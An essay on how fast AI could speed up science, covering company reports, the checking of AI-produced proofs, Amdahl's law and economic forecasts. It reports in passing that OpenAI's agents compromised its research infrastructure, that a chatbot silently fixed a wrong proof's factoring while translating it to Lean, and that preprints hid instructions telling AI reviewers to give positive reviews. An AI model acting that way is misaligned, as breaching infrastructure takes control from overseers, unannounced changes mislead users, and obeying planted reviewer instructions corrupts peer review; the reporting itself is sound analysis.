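The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and they take it to be about 1. A model gains 6.5 index points when its training uses *e* (about 2.7) times as much computing power. Each index point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

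Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's best public model had risen by 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was unclear and might have been zero. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. A broader survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be about 4 per cent per point.

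On these numbers, progress doesn't seem to be sustaining itself yet, but the margin is small. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate is right and nothing else changes, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which the fourfold figure would pass. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they think the gain from each new point is rising.

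*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets out two conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough, and the computing power needed to run it must fall quickly enough for a fixed number of chips to cover the growing number of tasks. Each condition holds if its return is above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for reducing the computing power needed, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that varied the uncertain numbers. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't be used to answer the sceptics' main objection.

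### What the companies report

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the companies that sell the AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

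OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is based on the company's own metrics (Fortune, 2026). People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

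The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites Anthropic's report that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code and that human review has become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that each engineer now adds about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a good engineer may improve a program by making it shorter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a public test in which an AI reruns the code and data behind published papers. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test 15 months later. Rerunning published work is useful, but the original researchers had already chosen the question and written the code.

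Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. The company hasn't published the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in July 2026 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*), giving agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show why counting code or experiments can overstate progress.

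### Safety pauses

Safety decisions also limited the pace of AI research in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model further because early evidence suggested that the model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

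In the following week, OpenAI's reinforcement-learning teams used 59 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models and 17 per cent more on other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 per cent. The restrictions slowed work on Astra-class models, but most of the computing power this freed went to other experiments.

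## How long does it take others to check a result?

An AI that finishes an experiment on a computer in an afternoon may still wait months before anyone else relies on the result. During that time, others vet the result, which can mean repeating the measurement, checking the reasoning, or deciding as a community to rely on it.

Repeating a measurement takes materials, equipment and as much time as the process lasts. Checking reasoning takes little besides thought, but the checker needs the complete argument and any data or code it depends on. A community deciding whether to accept a result needs trust, and often an institution with the authority to decide, such as a journal, a prize committee or a drug regulator.

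### Neutrinos that arrived too early

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have, which special relativity doesn't allow.

Other physicists could test the claim against old data immediately. The neutrinos seemed to be faster than light by about one part in 40,000. At that speed, the neutrinos from the supernova of 1987, which is 168,000 light years away, should have arrived about four years before its light, but they were only a few hours ahead. Those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's, so it was still possible that only high-energy neutrinos outrun light. Within a week, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that such neutrinos would lose much of their energy on the way to Italy, and the ones OPERA detected hadn't.

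These were good reasons to doubt the result, but they didn't show what had gone wrong. That autumn CERN sent shorter pulses, which let OPERA time each neutrino separately, and 20 neutrinos again appeared to travel faster than light. The new test ruled out one possible mistake but used the same timing equipment. In early 2012 the team found that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, while a clock that ran slightly fast had hidden part of the delay. In March the team running ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, reported that seven neutrinos from the same pulses had arrived when expected for particles travelling at the speed of light. By June measurements from all four detectors there showed no neutrinos travelling faster than light.

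Settling the matter took less than nine months because the beam and the other detectors already existed. If physicists had needed to build a second detector first, it would have taken years.

### A superconductor anyone could make

On 22 July 2023, a team in Seoul claimed that a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, called LK-99, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Every known superconductor needs either extreme cold or enormous pressure. Many groups tried to make LK-99 at once, because the ingredients were cheap and a laboratory with an ordinary furnace could produce a sample in three or four days.

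The first failures were weak evidence against the claim because the recipe was unreliable. Suppose only one attempt in ten would produce a superconducting sample even if the claim was true. One failure would then multiply the odds that the claim was true by 0.9, and ten failures would still leave those odds at about a third of their original value.

Finding out what had misled the LK-99 team was more useful. They had reported a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 °C. The chemist Prashant Jain recognised this as roughly the temperature at which copper sulfide, an impurity the recipe produces, changes structure. A group in Beijing measured a similar drop in copper sulfide itself. Researchers in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found they were insulators. By 16 August, 25 days after the claim, *Nature* had reported that LK-99 wasn't a superconductor.

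Jain's reasoning saved time because he needed only published numbers and his knowledge of copper sulfide. Somebody still had to make the pure crystals, but this was quick because the chemistry takes days.

### Eight years of repeating cancer experiments

Most replications attract less interest than LK-99 and are much harder to do. In 2013 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. When it ended in 2021, it had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Of the effects it tested, 46 per cent met more of the project's criteria for success than they failed. When the original paper had reported a positive effect, the repeated experiment typically found one 85 per cent smaller.

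Tumours in mice take weeks or months to grow, which is too short to explain the eight years. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough for someone else to repeat, so the staff had to ask the original authors for details and materials. About a third gave little or no help. A self-driving laboratory could avoid much of this problem, because its software has to specify every step and the laboratory can publish those instructions with the result.

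### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians can check a proof without any apparatus, although an expert may need months to read a long one. A proof assistant is a computer program that checks proofs. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. The author or an AI can find the steps by any method, including guesswork. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

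Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A correct formal statement is that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets "larger than *n*", Lean will accept a very short proof, because 3 and 5 work for every *n*. People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds some conditions that software can help check, for example that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

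### From the Kepler conjecture to Navier–Stokes

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on very large computer calculations. After years of work, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99 per cent certain it was correct but couldn't check everything. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the proof with older proof assistants. The project finished in August 2014, more than 11 years later, and most of that time went into translating the argument into formal language.

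AI can now do this translation far faster. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal system had solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. In OpenAI's proof, the flow breaks down under an outside force, which the official problem allows. Finding the proof took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. The two formal checks aren't strictly comparable, because the Kepler proof included far more calculation and Hales's team had less existing formal mathematics to build on. But those differences are far too small to explain a drop from 11 years to 17 hours.

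Mathematicians outside OpenAI compiled the Lean code successfully and generally think the theorem is correct. They have had more trouble with the 166-page written proof. James Maynard of Oxford said it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports.

The written proof and the Lean proof also differed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point to an estimate that needs four extra derivatives (rates of change) in the paper but five in the Lean code, so the Lean version proves something slightly weaker. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument to reach a different bound. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. To show how this can happen, they gave a chatbot a wrong proof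 of a true statement and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and the proof factorised the polynomial incorrectly. The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof.

Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can largely ignore the mismatch between the Lean code and the paper, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

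### A day for 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code long. The next day, specialists certified it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. The specialists ran the checkers on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

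This was quick partly because experts had already written and vetted a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. In about a week, Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Kepler referees took years to become that confident.

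On 26 October, OpenAI announced that it had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Five outside physicists took until 10 November to say they were satisfied. They confirmed that the formal version matched the problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

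However fast people work, they can't finish checking a result if part of the evidence is missing. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that fluid flow can break down without any outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they didn't release a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the result.

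### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others for problems ranging from proofs to citations.

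Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but this isn't a good estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of the others carefully by then. About 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check contain errors, possibly serious ones.

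International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include an argument for a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. This claim has since gained outside support from Alpöge's theorem, which implies that the weaker version is true, although OpenAI's argument for it could still be wrong.

If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript (an invented figure), one specialist would need about 28 years to check all 722. A hundred specialists could finish in 15 weeks, but for many of these problems only a few people in the world have the right expertise.

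### When a community relies on a result

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solutions to the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. Hindustan Times reports that on 11 September the institute said the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In early December the institute still hadn't decided on the Riemann prize, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

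Mathematicians can use the result without waiting for the institute. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and that assumption is now proved, even though nobody has read the whole proof. Understanding the proof will take longer. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that conceptual understanding is the main goal and that the processes leading to it "invariably take time and are based on human interaction" (The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). They are probably right about human understanding, but people often rely on results they don't understand.

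### Waiting for referees

In most fields the usual check is peer review, in which a journal asks other researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. Björk and Solomon found in 2013 that the average time from submission to publication ranged from nine months in chemistry to 18 months in business and economics. In biomedicine, a typical paper takes about 100 days from submission to acceptance. A referee usually spends about five hours on a report, so three referees spend about 15 hours in total. Nearly all the remaining time goes to finding referees, waiting for them to start, and revising the paper.

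An AI reviewer could remove much of that delay if its reports were good enough. Weixin Liang and colleagues compared comments by GPT-4, a model from 2023, with referees' reports on papers in *Nature* journals. The model's points overlapped with a referee's by 31 per cent on average, while two referees' points overlapped by 29 per cent. This overlap doesn't show that the model's points were correct.

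Finding serious errors is a harder test. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues gave AI models 83 papers with known errors, most of them serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21 per cent of the errors, and only 6 per cent of the problems it reported were among the known errors. Current models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to what AI reviewers can do now. Human referees often miss serious errors too. When the *BMJ* sent referees papers with nine major errors planted in each, the referees found fewer than three per paper on average.

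Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions to AI systems, such as to give only positive reviews.

### Can checking keep up?

DeBardeleben argues that as machine reasoning becomes abundant, candidate results can be produced much faster than anyone can validate them. Even a small imbalance is enough to cause long delays. If a field produces 100 results a month and can check 60, it has 480 waiting after a year, and a new result joining the back of the queue waits eight months.

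DeBardeleben partly accepts that capable AI should also speed up checking, since much of checking is reasoning. Recent mathematics supports this, because translating proofs into formal language used to be the slowest part of formal checking and AI now does it in hours. OpenAI's manuscripts without Lean proofs may mainly need computing power and someone to confirm the formal statements.

Outside mathematics, no proof checker can certify an argument, so people may have to trust AI reviewers that miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses a certain error 30 per cent of the time. Three reviewers with independent failures would all miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time, but three copies that fail on the same papers would still miss it 30 per cent of the time. OPERA's second test of neutrino speed had the same weakness, because it used the same faulty cable as the first.

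Physical tests also have to wait for equipment. In an example from DeBardeleben, AI agents propose 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive extreme conditions, and simulations cut these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two.

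## If thinking became nearly free, how much faster would science go?

The answer depends first on how much of a project's time goes on thinking now. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation can't speed up the whole by more than the remaining parts allow. Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. If a stage takes a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, it then takes *f*/*s* of that time, and the whole project speeds up by a factor of

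1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

Suppose a project spends 60 per cent of its time on thinking, 25 per cent waiting for experiments, and 15 per cent on vetting and permission. (The shares are invented.) Each row of the table adds one improvement to those above it:

| Improvement | Thinking | Experiments | Vetting and permission | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 15% | 100% | 1 |
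| Thinking becomes free | 0 | 25% | 15% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| Experiments run five times faster | 0 | 5% | 15% | 20% | 5 times |
| Vetting and permission take half as long | 0 | 5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 8 times |

A five-year project would take two years if thinking took no time, and seven and a half months with all three improvements. The speedup from each improvement depends on which ones are already in place. Faster experiments alone would speed up the original project by a factor of only 1.25, but they would double the speed of a project in which thinking already takes no time.

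### What the law leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes that the stages stay the same, but free thinking would change them. A researcher who could give every experiment a year's thought in an afternoon would probably need fewer experiments. If that halved the time spent on them, free thinking would speed up the example project by a factor of 3.6 instead of 2.5.

A new method can also remove a stage that a calculation using Amdahl's law would treat as fixed. In the late 1920s, doctors tested for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into young mice and dissecting them about four days later. Biochemists later developed antibodies that detect the pregnancy hormone directly, so a test no longer needs mice and takes a few minutes at home.

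The law can also be too optimistic. If nearly free thinking produced so many results that reviewers took twice as long to vet them, the speed-up would fall from 2.5 times to 1.8 times.

Amdahl's law also concerns the duration of one project, while a field can run many at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra computers to do more work in the same time. If a field had enough laboratories to run ten times as many projects at once, each 2.5 times as fast, it would produce 25 times as many results a year. But each result would still take at least 40% as long as it does now.

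### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory work, and it runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five factors that would limit what it could achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, including experiments that must follow one another
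- the need for data that nobody has collected
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems
- constraints from humans, such as laws, trial rules and habits
- physical laws.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing a cell test that replaces an animal test. He guesses that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after such an AI exists.

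Amodei bases the guess on a small number of key discoveries, perhaps one a year, which he thinks drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as better microscopes and CRISPR gene editing. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many began as small, unfashionable projects, so money doesn't seem to be the main limit. Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

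He also argues that many could have come years earlier, and points out that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use in gene editing. This example is weaker than it looks, because even a better thinker would have had to do the experiments that came first, though they might have done them much sooner. In 2007, biologists first showed experimentally that CRISPR protects bacteria against viruses, and they did not identify an RNA molecule that the editing tool needed until 2011.

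Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require science to move at least 100 times faster, but the longer period leaves time for experiments that have to follow one another. Fitting a century of progress into a year would require a great many things to work the first time. By Liang's arithmetic, a project with 100 steps, each 99 per cent reliable, has only a 37 per cent chance of finishing without a failure.

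Taking a new drug through all three phases of trials can use up most of Amodei's 5 to 10 years. He argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug could get through in about a year, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. This is plausible for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, but it can't apply to doubling the human lifespan, which is also on his list. He concedes in a footnote that people might not know within the period whether that had succeeded.

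### Too cautious or too bold?

Several commenters on LessWrong's repost of Amodei's essay thought he had underestimated AI. They saw no reason for it to stop improving once it was somewhat better than the best people. One suggested that far more capable AI could multiply energy production and computing power until many calculations that are now impossible became practical. Another thought that nanotechnology, or failing that humanlike robots, would speed up physical experiments at least tenfold.

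Amodei had partly anticipated this objection. He expects AI to keep getting smarter, but thinks each gain in intelligence will matter less as other factors limit progress. A commenter replied that nobody can be confident those limits are unavoidable if more intellectual work goes into overcoming them than civilisation has ever spent on any subject. That is a fair point, but it isn't evidence that they can be avoided, and robots and power stations also take time to build. Faster robots wouldn't be enough either. In the example project, if thinking took no time, making experiments ten times faster instead of five would raise the overall speed-up only from 5 to 5.7, because vetting takes most of the remaining time.

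Other critics think Amodei is too optimistic. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that the work AI automates isn't what holds up most biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, if it comes at all, and recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years. These delays slow research today, but a funder could decide to award grants in a week.

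EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the world has already added a huge number of researchers without a matching rise in growth. This is a harder problem for anyone who expects a "country of geniuses" to transform the economy. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the steady improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Extra researchers can still help, since progress might well have slowed without them, but ten times the research effort may produce much less than ten times the progress.

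Kapoor and Narayanan go further in *Could AI slow science?* They point out that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 12 years, while most attempts to measure progress find it flat or slowing. If producing papers isn't the bottleneck, they argue, using AI to produce more is like adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. It could even slow progress by adding errors and making it harder for new ideas to get noticed. They also worry that accurate prediction could replace understanding. Astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth kept improving their predictions by adding circles to their model, and an AI could have helped them do so for much longer.

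Their argument is strong against AI that mostly writes papers, but weaker against the AI Amodei has in mind, which would also run experiments, look for errors and invent instruments. Measures of progress are also very uncertain, since nobody has a good way to compare the discovery of DNA's structure with a thousand modest results.

### Hebenstreit's estimates

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could speed up biomedical research using reported figures instead of guesses. They collected 20 speed-ups from 16 publications and found two clusters. In the lower cluster, speed-ups were below 3 times. In the higher one, they were above 10 times for physical tasks and above 50 times for cognitive tasks. The researchers therefore assume that current AI could make both kinds of work about twice as fast, and that much more advanced AI could make physical tasks up to 25 times faster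 and cognitive tasks up to 100 times faster.

They then apply these factors to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months are biological waiting that nothing can shorten. The project's duration is

compressible time / speed-up + incompressible time

Current AI would cut the 36 months to 19.5. The advanced AI would cut them to 24/100 + 9/25 + 3, or 3.6 months, which is ten times faster. The three months of waiting would then make up 83 per cent of the project. If the advanced AI sped up only the cognitive work, the project would take about a year.

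The tenfold result assumes that ethics approval and publication also become 100 times faster, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count them as cognitive tasks. Most of the time they take now is spent waiting for other people. If vetting and permission took up 15 per cent of the 36 months and didn't get any faster, the project would take about nine months, and the speed-up would be only fourfold.

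Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers how the advanced factors would apply to projects they had led. These projects had taken six years on average, with 73 per cent of the time spent on cognitive tasks. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the factor was too high, and seven of eight thought the same for generating hypotheses and for running experiments. They found large gains more believable in paperwork. Four of seven thought the factor was plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight thought so for writing papers. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit.

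Eight people are too few to show what biologists in general think. They know well where time goes in a laboratory but aren't necessarily experts on future AI, so their doubts about running experiments deserve more weight than their doubts about generating hypotheses.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones models Amodei's question of how much extra intelligence would help. In his model, doing one research task brilliantly can't fully make up for doing another badly. His main examples use bottlenecks as strong as those in Amdahl's law, a strength he thinks is about right for a typical field. He bases that judgment on an estimate drawn from differences between the people on research teams, so it may not hold for machines.

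About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. Suppose machines did all of that third and became infinitely productive. Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. Benjamin Jones gets 1.5², or 2.25, because a laboratory could spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks. A simple calculation of time leaves out this gain, but money can't shorten some tasks, such as waiting for a mouse to age.

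The gains are much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, the maximum speed-up is 4 times if they take over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times for half, and 225 times for 90 per cent. For a tenfold speed-up, they would have to take over slightly more than half. These figures assume that microscopes and particle colliders become infinitely productive too, so the real limits would be lower.

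The share of tasks that AI can take over varies greatly between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts software, where even the testing is digital, with drugs and chips. Benjamin Jones, an economist, cautions that although a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

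Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume even stronger bottlenecks, or "weak links", with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. If tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would grow by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(0.3/0.7)

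If all the cognitive work that people do makes up a third of the economy, infinite productivity in that work would multiply output by less than 1.2. Even infinite productivity in 95 per cent of tasks would multiply output by only 3.6.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates research as well as production. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until incomes become infinite in the model around 2060.

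The slow scenario depends on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, an approach they call "heroic". On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that figure drops to 0.1 percentage points.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) cites choosing which hypothesis to test as an example of work that people must still do. That is true of today's research, but an AI that made thinking nearly free would presumably choose hypotheses too. Research would then be limited by physical work and by decisions that people refuse to delegate.

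### Did innovation speed up in the Second World War?

The war is a useful comparison because it changed money, staffing and permission without making anyone more intelligent. In *Think Twice*, Anissimov guesses that innovation ran three to four times faster than in a similar period before it. Removing every delay from the example project without speeding up the thinking would make it only 1.67 times as fast. To reach a factor of three or four, many more people would also have to share the thinking, as happened in some fields during the war.

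The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) organised much of America's wartime research and signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities. It concentrated on urgent military problems, often paid for several approaches at once, and worked on production before research had finished. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that the places where this work happened went on to produce more patents than similar places until at least the 1970s, and that American invention shifted towards the technologies the OSRD had supported.

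These findings show a large and lasting effect on where invention happened and what it was about, but they don't give an overall rate that could confirm Anissimov's guess. Total American patent applications fell by about a quarter between 1940 and 1943. Patents are a poor measure of innovation in wartime, when many inventors are in uniform and others are too busy to file, but a threefold overall rise seems unlikely.

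Wartime urgency helped expand penicillin production but did not yield a practical chemical synthesis. Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect in 1928, and a team at Oxford had treated patients with it by 1941. American production then rose more than 300-fold between 1943 and 1945, thanks to better strains of mould and fermentation in large tanks. Over the same period, hundreds of British and American chemists tried to make penicillin without mould, but John Sheehan did not complete the first planned synthesis until 1957.

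Anissimov's factor may be about right for turning known science into a few favoured technologies. His list leaves out both failures, such as synthetic penicillin, and the research that scientists gave up to work on weapons. An AI workforce might not have to give up other research, because it could work on neglected subjects at the same time.

### What becomes scarce

In the example project, once thinking is free, experiments take 62.5 per cent of the remaining time, and vetting and permission take the rest. DeBardeleben calls this kind of change a "scarcity inversion". He argues that if reasoning becomes abundant, four other things become scarce: good choices about what to pursue, access to the physical world, validated conclusions, and institutions with the authority to act.

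In his view, even an AI that chose and checked well couldn't get a measurement nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf, by reasoning alone. The point about measurements is as strong as Kelly's original argument about experiments. The point about authority depends on what people decide, because they may insist that a named person approve each dangerous experiment, but they could also let an AI approve most of them.

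More thinking can also stop being useful before an experiment has begun. DeBardeleben cites a system that generated hypotheses by linking scientific concepts over up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the concepts it added were no longer getting further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between concepts. This is only one system, but it illustrates why a laboratory with unlimited reasoning would still have to decide when to stop thinking and run an experiment.

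DeBardeleben also warns that thousands of proposals can look good separately while sharing one mistaken assumption. He recommends that laboratories reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove such an assumption wrong. (He works at Los Alamos, which has rare equipment and secret data, so the future he describes would make his employer more important.)

### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts differ widely. In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their claim is similar to Amodei's but covers technology in general. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones expects AI to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era, but to add only modestly to growth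 in the medium term.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in less than three years. The fastest scenario Charles Jones considers reaches 13 per cent, which would double it in less than six. The blogger expects automation to arrive much earlier than Jones does, and disagrees with him about how much the tasks not yet automated will hold back growth. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks.

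Economic growth is an imperfect guide to the pace of science. A cure for a rare disease may add almost nothing to output, and a discovery can take decades to affect output. It may also be a long time before anyone can tell from growth figures whether AI can take over the last human tasks. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two main scenarios, growth over the next 75 years is practically the same whether AI eventually automates every task or permanently leaves 3 per cent of them to people.
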